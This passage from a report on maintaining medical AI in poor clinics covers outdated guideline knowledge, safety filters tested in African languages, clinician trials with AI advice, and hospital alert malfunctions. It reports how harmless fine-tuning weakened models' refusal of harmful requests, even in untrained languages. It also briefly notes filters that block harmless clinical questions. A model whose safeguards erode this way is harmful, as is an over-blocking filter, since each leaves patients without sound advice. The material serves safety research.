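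*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model's outdated knowledge can affect cancer care. A model may assign the wrong stage to a tumour because the staging rules have changed, which leads to the wrong treatment plan. It may recommend a treatment that the guideline has dropped. It may also support old advice with evidence that was sound when the previous guideline appeared, which makes the mistake harder to spot. A cancer specialist might recognise the old guideline, but a nurse in a clinic with no specialist probably would not.

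An assistant may name the wrong source when a user asks where its advice comes from. When Tan and colleagues asked models to name the guideline behind a recommendation, the best model was right 29.7% of the time and the worst 3.6%.

Models scored low for following guidelines in Tan and colleagues' test, from 21.8% for Llama 3 8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. These scores do not measure ageing alone. Some of the guidelines, which date from 2015 to August 2025, appeared after the older models' release, but a model can also fail to follow a recommendation it has seen many times. The guidelines came from nine countries and regions, none of them in Africa, and from two international organisations, including WHO. A model that follows Canadian guidelines well may still lack information about the drugs a Malawian clinic stocks.

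The obvious remedy for an outdated model is to put the new guideline in its instructions. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well that works. They collected 1,709 changes to recommendations from successive editions of clinical guidelines. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition, and asked them to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every part of the revision.

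| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, gave clinically incorrect answers to about one question in twelve even when given the new evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, which a clinic could more easily run on its own computer, was wrong on about one in four. Medical training did not give the MedGemma family of models a clear advantage over general models of similar size.

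Many errors were omissions, such as a missing condition that decides which patients should get a treatment. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. This happened more often when the guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence cut the overall rate to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct, but did not clearly increase the share that included the whole revision.

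GPT-5 had also extracted the guideline changes, so its mistakes could have affected both the questions and the grades. As a check, two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 156 included the whole revision and that 61 of the other 144 were clinically incorrect.

The test was easier than the charity's situation in one respect, because the researchers had already found the right guideline. If nobody updates the summary in the charity's instructions, the model receives only the old advice, perhaps with an instruction to follow it. A better model might then do more harm by following the outdated summary more closely.

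Zeng and colleagues' error rates also don't measure how often patients are harmed. Outdated advice harms a patient only if a nurse asks about something that has changed, receives the old advice and acts on it, and the old treatment is worse for that patient.

### Filters and refusals in African languages

Developers build and test most safeguards in English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters in English and ten African languages. Each model was given a set of written rules and a conversation between a user and an assistant, and had to decide whether the assistant had broken the rules. The conversations were based on questions written by African experts, including health workers. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses violations or raises false alarms.

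| Filter | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

When all the text was in an African language, 14 of the 15 models scored lower than in English. The exception, PolyGuard, scored only 58 in English. Across the models, the error rate was 24% in Swahili but 44% in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. An organisation that tested its filter in Swahili could not assume that it would work as well in Malawi.

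All seven models with at least 20 billion parameters did better when the rules stayed in English. A charity that translated its rules for local staff might therefore weaken its filter, and would do better to keep an English copy for the software. Faulty translations may explain part of the difference, since the team used machine translation and native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages.

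In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested both safety filters and the answers assistants give. They used a language model, Grok 3, to generate harmful and harmless requests set in African countries. Native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe and checked the machine translations. The tests covered English and ten African languages, with about 1,000 requests per language. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 2,500 answers from each assistant. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for safety in English and 96.7 in the African languages. The drop was larger for Gemma 4 31B (87.5 to 68.5), Tiny Aya Global (79.6 to 49.0) and Llama 3.1 8B (76.0 to 32.2). The small models that suit a clinic with a poor internet connection therefore had some of the weakest safeguards in the languages its patients are likely to speak.

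Some apparent refusals were just incoherent replies. Llama 3.1 8B's language quality score fell from 74.1 in English to 8.4 in the African languages, and many models responded to harmful requests with garbled or incomplete text. These replies would count as safe in a test that treats every unhelpful reply as a refusal. A patient who reports heavy bleeding and gets a garbled reply receives no advice or referral.

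Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the other filters tended to block harmless ones. Too much blocking can also be dangerous in a clinic, for instance if a filter stops a nurse's question about treating an overdose because the question mentions poison.

Both studies compare languages at a single point in time, so they do not show that filters get worse with age. They show why some filters are harder to keep up to date. Llama Guard 3 relies on categories fixed during training, so covering a new kind of harm requires retraining. A filter like gpt-oss-safeguard reads written rules each time it runs, so the charity can update it by editing a document. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters on African-language examples, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A poor clinic could afford to run such a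 small filter, but somebody would still have to retrain it.

### Safeguards after local fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It is a reasonable form of maintenance when an organisation wants to teach a model local medical terms or a local language, but it can also damage the model's safeguards, even if every example is harmless.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Afterward, the model refused 57.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, down from 87.0%. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a team that tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed the drop in refusals. The harmful requests included questions about making illegal drugs, which a nurse is unlikely to ask. The result shows that a safeguard failed,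 but not that the model gave worse advice about patients.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3 8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information, reasoning about the timing of events, and treating demographic groups fairly.

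*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made some models safer and others less safe. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they were built on, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. The paper concludes that developers can preserve safety during medical fine-tuning, but only if they set out to do so.

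The damage may also appear in only some languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models, each time on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. Repeated runs and different settings produced a total of 357 models, including the originals. They measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

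Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many in Portuguese as before. Qwen3 0.6B usually complied less often after fine-tuning, perhaps because its answers had become worse in general. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability. In about two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when a model was fine-tuned and tested in the same non-English language than when it was fine-tuned and tested in English. Someone who checked safety only in English could therefore miss the rise.

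Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They tested it on 291 harmful requests and used another model to flag unsafe answers. The share of flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they left out the Korean examples, so fine-tuning in one language can weaken safeguards in another. Automatic grading may exaggerate these figures.

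Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found that unsafe answers had increased, but by only 40% to 75% as much as the automatic grader reported. The grader also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, which suggests it was reacting partly to a change in style. Hawkins and colleagues also graded answers automatically, after translating them back into English, so their figures may have a similar bias.

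The model also refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili, which was not in its training examples. Its refusal rate fell by 9.3 percentage points from 50.9%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the automatic grader agreed with human labels less often in Swahili than the team's standard required. A Kenyan organisation that wanted a reliable figure would need Swahili speakers to read the model's answers.

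Repairs are possible, but they need testing too because they can make a model less safe and less competent. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of the original model's refusals and added five copies of each to the training examples. This reduced the damage in Korean, but the model then refused more harmless requests. *SafeTune* tested a repair that adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters directly. A mild adjustment took three seconds and raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%. In a separate run, a full-strength adjustment cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options.

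### Local questions for retesting

Some of the material a clinic would need for retesting already exists. Besides the Kenyan scenarios, PATH describes two sets of questions and answers. The Nigerian set has more than 9,000 in five languages, some with photographs or recordings, and the Rwandan set has 5,600 in English and Kinyarwanda. Community health workers supplied the questions and local doctors wrote the answers.

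Experts in both countries graded answers from several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since shut down. Its grades no longer help anyone choose a Google model, but a maintainer could put the same questions to its replacement. The doctors' answers will go out of date as national guidelines change, so someone has to update the test as well as the assistant.

Most published tests also provide little information about handover. Endless Health and The Agency Fund list reliable handovers, medical accuracy and avoidance of harm among the qualities that their ten organisations may measure. They warn that a tool with a strong test score may not work safely in a clinic. A test can show that an assistant told a patient to see a doctor, but not whether a doctor was available or whether the patient could afford the journey.

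Few organisations have health records good enough to show what happens to patients. Rethink Priorities found that health organisations using frontier models seldom measured outcomes rigorously, and that the best-studied tools tended to rely on older kinds of AI.

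## Trials of health workers using AI advice

Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan have compared clinicians' work with and without AI advice, or with sound and faulty advice, because testing a model on its own cannot show how often health workers act on its mistakes. These trials help show whether a well-supported tool improves care and whether health workers catch its mistakes. The second question matters more when a system is neglected, because the health worker may be the only safeguard left.

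### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients, often with no specialist to ask. As an officer types notes into the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o with instructions that include a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

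*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR that Michigan Public republished, describes a case where the tool worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether such cases add up to better health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants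 phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure.

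The raw and adjusted figures can differ in direction because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, which left the two groups with different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If AI cut failures by a fifth at each of two hypothetical clinics, but most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker people, the raw failure rate could still be higher with AI than without it.

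| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both together | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The adjusted figure is the better guide because the bottom row, read alone, makes it look as if AI made care worse. But the adjusted figure is still rough. The trial had 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, which is too few to measure differences between clinics well. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the estimation method pulls the clinics' results towards one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

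The trial was also too small for the effect being studied. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

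Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that care with AI is as safe as care without it, because a trial of this size could easily miss a rare, severe harm.

### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The clearest benefit was in the records. The Kenyan physicians rated 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or in how officers used malaria drugs and managed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition.

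The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4.2%). Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The physicians judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved sound advice, even if every neutral or unsafe alert was among them. The officers' mistakes therefore seem to have been mainly disregarding good advice or following only part of it.

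A review of red alerts cannot find errors in care that the tool marked with a green tick, and, as with missed cases in tuberculosis screening, nothing prompts anyone to check again. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, suggests that these errors are common. Physicians who rated visits without seeing the tool's responses found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green.

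Officers responded differently to an older version of the tool, which gave advice only when they pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%) and invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses. In one of those responses, the model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

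Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the officer's final notes, but officers acted on only about 22% of the beneficial ones. The 58% is probably too high as a measure of how often officers accepted wrong advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed or failed to mention a mistake the officer had already made, which would have been in the final notes anyway. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed by the advice.

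The 7.8% figure covers every kind of advice from a version of the tool without Kenyan guidelines in its instructions, while the 4.2% figure covers only red alerts, so the fall from one to the other does not show that the tool became safer.

### What active support added

The study by Korom and colleagues also shows how much the benefit depended on people. Penda gave AI Consult to half of its officers at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the researchers analysed 39,849 visits. The tool ran invisibly for the other officers so that the researchers could see which alerts it would have given. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In visits from March onwards, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

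OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employed seven of its authors, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. The physicians did not know which officers had AI, which limits the scope for bias. But two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. There was also no clear benefit to patients: 3.8% of those in the AI group said eight days later that they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and most patients did not answer the call. (OpenAI's part in the later trial was smaller. It gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.)

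In the first month, Penda trained officers and collected their feedback on the tool, but made no organised effort to change how they used it. Penda's managers then noticed that officers with AI Consult were leaving serious alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't see them, in 35% to 40% of visits. They appointed an experienced colleague at each clinic to help the others, coached individual officers, and showed each one how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

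| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks, with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda was also repairing the software. When many officers used the tool at once, its responses arrived too late to help. Testing before the launch had not revealed this delay, and staff discovered it by sitting with officers as they worked. Engineers then cut the average response time to less than three seconds.

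Red alerts were not reliably visible during that month either. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the officer had seen them. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit during which the hidden tool raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs.

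The study contains some signs of what might happen if support stopped. Most officers resolved more alerts as the weeks went on, but those who left the most unresolved began resolving fewer again before the study ended, and the researchers suspect they had lost interest. Complaints would not have warned the managers of bad prescribing. Only 7.9% of patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they expected.

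In the later trial, an error in the record system's settings gave AI Consult to some officers in the control group. Staff noticed and corrected it because the trial depended on knowing who had the tool. A clinic outside a trial has less reason to check, so the same kind of error could switch the tool off without anyone noticing.

### When the reviewer has examined the patient

Both Kenyan studies judged the quality of care largely from written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with three years' training examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Neither version affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without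 being told which was which.

The study included 660 patients, but the ratings cover about 450 because a software error at the start of the study always showed physicians the unassisted plan first.

After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower, a difference that chance could explain. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from about 38% to 36%.

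Results were similar for laboratory tests for three common conditions. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each set found one case. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The one that would have been positive was dropped because of a misunderstanding. The model's advice was to make sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Overall, patients with these conditions were no more likely to get the right treatment.

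Three academic physicians then reviewed the written notes of 59 patients, whom the researchers had picked mainly because the original plan was risky or the revision had greatly changed the risk. They judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met these 59 patients found a reduction of only four points, which chance could explain.

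Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics valued the extra care the model recommended for these patients more highly than the physicians on site did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks. The physicians on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Either way, a clinic that checks its AI tool only by auditing notes may conclude that the tool is better than it is.

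The Nigerian study also measured how well health workers separated good advice from bad. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, while the others would have moved it further away or had no clear effect. Of the changes that health workers adopted, 58% brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than picking at random. This measure is imperfect because another language model classified the suggestions, and because the physicians too failed to order tests for most patients with anaemia or a urinary infection.

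Health workers reported an error by the model for only 0.5% of patients, yet when they left the study, 56% of them agreed that its advice contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers rarely reported errors because each report required a written explanation. A supplier that relied on such reports would think its product rarely made errors.

### Deliberate errors

Unlike these studies, the Pakistani trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* controlled when the advice was wrong. Its 44 participants were unusually well prepared doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors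 into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these scores average all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound recommendations, the difference on the other three was about twice as large. Use of the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

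In the trial, training did not protect doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show how often such advice misleads doctors in a clinic, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, a far higher rate than reviewers found in AI Consult's red alerts. It also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because every doctor had access to AI.

A simulated study of 223 health professionals compared their decisions with and without AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A clinic with junior staff and no laboratory would therefore be at greater risk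 of following wrong advice. Explaining a recommendation does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong one more.

Health workers who learn to trust a tool while it is accurate may find its later errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A tool that works well at launch and then deteriorates would put health workers in a similar position, though over years rather than 50 images.

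Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments. The Kenyan officers also ignored much of AI Consult's advice. People in an experiment know that the AI's suggestions are being studied, while an officer seeing five or six patients an hour may hardly read them. But ignoring most advice is not the same as catching errors in it, and none of the trials in working clinics planted errors to test whether staff would notice them.

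### Is an imperfect tool better than no specialist?

Supporters of these tools can argue that even a fallible second opinion may be an improvement, because a clinical officer in Nairobi or a health worker in Kano often has nobody to consult.

The trials support part of this. Unaided care leaves plenty of room for improvement. In Kano, 64% of the original plans contained errors, and reviewers of the 2024 Kenyan records had safety concerns about 37% of officers' notes before the model commented on them. Models also do well in written tests. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

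Doctors can benefit as well. In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors who used GPT-4o scored 71% and those who used conventional online resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, a university whose researchers took part. That 43% is lower than the 73.3% that doctors scored with half of their advice wrong, but the scores come from separate trials whose cases may have differed in difficulty, so they don't show that bad advice is better than none.

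A clinic without AI still has a health worker, so the useful comparison is between that person's work with and without the tool. For example, a health worker might choose the right treatment for 60% of patients when working alone, 80% after correct advice and 20% after wrong advice. The 60% is an assumption, and the other two figures are close to those of the inexperienced mammogram readers.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Patients who get the right treatment |
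|---|---|
| No tool | 60% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

The tool stops being useful when a third of its advice is wrong. In general, the break-even error rate is:

(accuracy with correct advice − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

For a better health worker, who is right 75% of the time alone, the tool becomes harmful once about 8% of its advice is wrong. The argument for an imperfect tool is therefore strongest where staff are least skilled, but those staff are also the least likely to notice that its error rate has risen. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If the mistakes caused by wrong advice are more dangerous than those health workers make alone, the tool becomes harmful at a lower error rate.

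By this standard, AI Consult as tested in 2025 looks worth using, if its overall error rate is close to the 4.2% of red alerts that reviewers criticised. The model was also cheap, at about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the model would cost about $16,000 annually. That excludes the cost of paying people to write its instructions, review its alerts and coach the officers, and the tool had shown little effect on diagnosis or treatment before the coaching began.

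The argument depends on the tool's current error rate, which may differ from its rate in 2025. If the health ministry revises a guideline or the supplier replaces the model, a clinic could move several rows down the table. A clinic that never checks a sample of the advice cannot tell which row it is on or whether the tool is still better than nothing.

Health workers' own accuracy can also change. Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that long reliance on AI will erode clinicians' skills, which would make the tool seem more valuable and make its failure more dangerous. In the earlier Kenyan study, however, the share of visits in which the tool's first response on any topic was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group over 11 weeks, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. Nobody knows which effect is larger over several years.

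### What happens in year three

All of these trials were short and closely supported. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks and followed each one for two weeks. The study before it lasted 11 weeks, the Nigerian study lasted four months, and the Pakistani doctors' test took 75 minutes. An independent safety board oversaw the Kenyan trial, which ran at clinics that already audited their records and gave staff regular feedback. In Kano, research staff accompanied patients through each step.

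No trial assigned clinics to a poorly maintained tool, so none can show whether officers still read the alerts in the third year, or whether anyone has updated the guidelines in the tool's instructions. The closest comparison is Penda's first month, when the tool was slow and officers left many alerts unresolved. But those officers were new to the tool. Officers who have used it for three years might have learned when to distrust it, or might have stopped looking at it.

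A larger trial would not easily fill the gap. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 139,000 patients would take more than three years, whereas the four withdrawn models in Facchini's audit lasted between eight weeks and 18 months. The researchers would have to change models partway through, so the result would not apply to any single model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily substitute a different model. This makes the tool easier to maintain, but Penda could be relying on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

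It would be more practical to start the experiment after launch. Researchers could stop coaching staff and reviewing alerts at randomly chosen clinics, continue both at the others, and plant a few harmless test cases to see which staff still caught errors. An ethics committee would probably require someone to monitor the unsupported clinics and intervene if patients were at risk. That would make those clinics safer than neglected ones, so the experiment would tend to understate the harm.

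## Case reports of decision support that broke or was abandoned

Hospitals sometimes let clinical tools deteriorate by accident, and a few have traced the causes. The most detailed account comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a teaching hospital in Boston. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the alerts the hospital's record system showed to doctors.

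### Four failures in Boston

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. An alert reminded doctors if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. The alert's rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099 in another part of the system, but nobody updated the rule.

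The alert failed gradually. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so doctors still got reminders about them. New patients had the new code, but they would not have needed a reminder for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code came off the drug. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when no alert appeared for his test patients while he was demonstrating the system. Staff fixed it the next day.

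The team then graphed the daily count of each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and found that one recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which answers would satisfy them. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert never appeared. An engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. The automatic log of changes was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

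The third fault began when programmers tidied the alert code to make it easier to maintain, expecting no effect on the alerts. The system then produced 1.24 million alerts in a few days, over three times the normal number. One recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The fourth alert recommends aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. It relied on a separate service to list these drugs. After a restart, a database fault made the service return an empty list, and doctors saw the recommendation for patients who were already taking aspirin.

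| Cause | Estimated effect on alerts | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed drug code | 9,774 missing | 39 months | A failed demonstration |
| Rule edited by mistake | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Graphs of alert counts, after the alert had resumed |
| Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Immediate reports from users |
| Faulty drug classification | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Reports from users almost at once |

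Doctors quickly complained about both faults that added alerts, while the two that removed alerts lasted for years. Tuberculosis software showed the same imbalance. Even after doctors complained, staff took 19 days to trace and fix the fault in the drug classification service.

These figures count alerts, not patients, and the same alert can appear several times for one patient. Some doctors would also have ordered the tests without a reminder. Wright and colleagues do not estimate how many children missed a lead test or assess whether any patient was harmed.

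### What carries over to learned models

All four alerts were hand-written rules at a rich hospital with its own programmers. None used machine learning, so they are not examples of a model's accuracy declining as the patient population changes.

Learned models also depend on other systems. They identify drugs and tests by their codes, and they may rely on outside services and on record software that other people upgrade. The change of item numbers at Beth Israel Deaconess, which badly degraded models in the replay by Nestor and colleagues, was the same kind of fault as the amiodarone one, on a larger scale.

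Learned models can be harder to check than written rules. When a written rule loses an input, its alerts often stop, and a simple count will show that. A learned model may still produce a score for every patient, but the scores will be worse. An engineer can also read a written rule and see that it refers to code 40, but can't see this in the parameters of a neural network.

Poor clinics often have the advantage of fewer systems that can fail. A laptop that scores X-rays offline does not depend on a drug dictionary or an outside server, but it still depends on the X-ray machine and on the threshold that staff have set.

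### Similar faults at other US hospitals

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software in US hospitals, through a mailing list to find out whether the Brigham was unusual. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and about two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions linked to record system upgrades, and eighteen had seen malfunctions linked to changes in codes or data fields. Nobody was totally confident that their checks would catch every fault before it reached users.

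The 93% describes only the hospitals in a small, self-selected sample. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure. On the other hand, respondents could report only the malfunctions they knew about.

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 cases from 14 US sites through interviews, an online form and searches of alert records. The last column of the table shows how a similar fault might appear in a learned model.

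| Cause | Cases | Similar fault in a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule designed or built wrongly | 25 | Staff set the wrong threshold or choose the wrong patients at launch |
| New code or changed value | 16 | An input disappears or changes its units |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An upgrade alters the data that reach the model |
| Error in moving a rule between computer systems | 7 | The live version differs from the one that staff tested |
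| Failure of an outside service | 4 | The supplier's server stops responding |
| Other | 6 | Someone switches the tool off by mistake |

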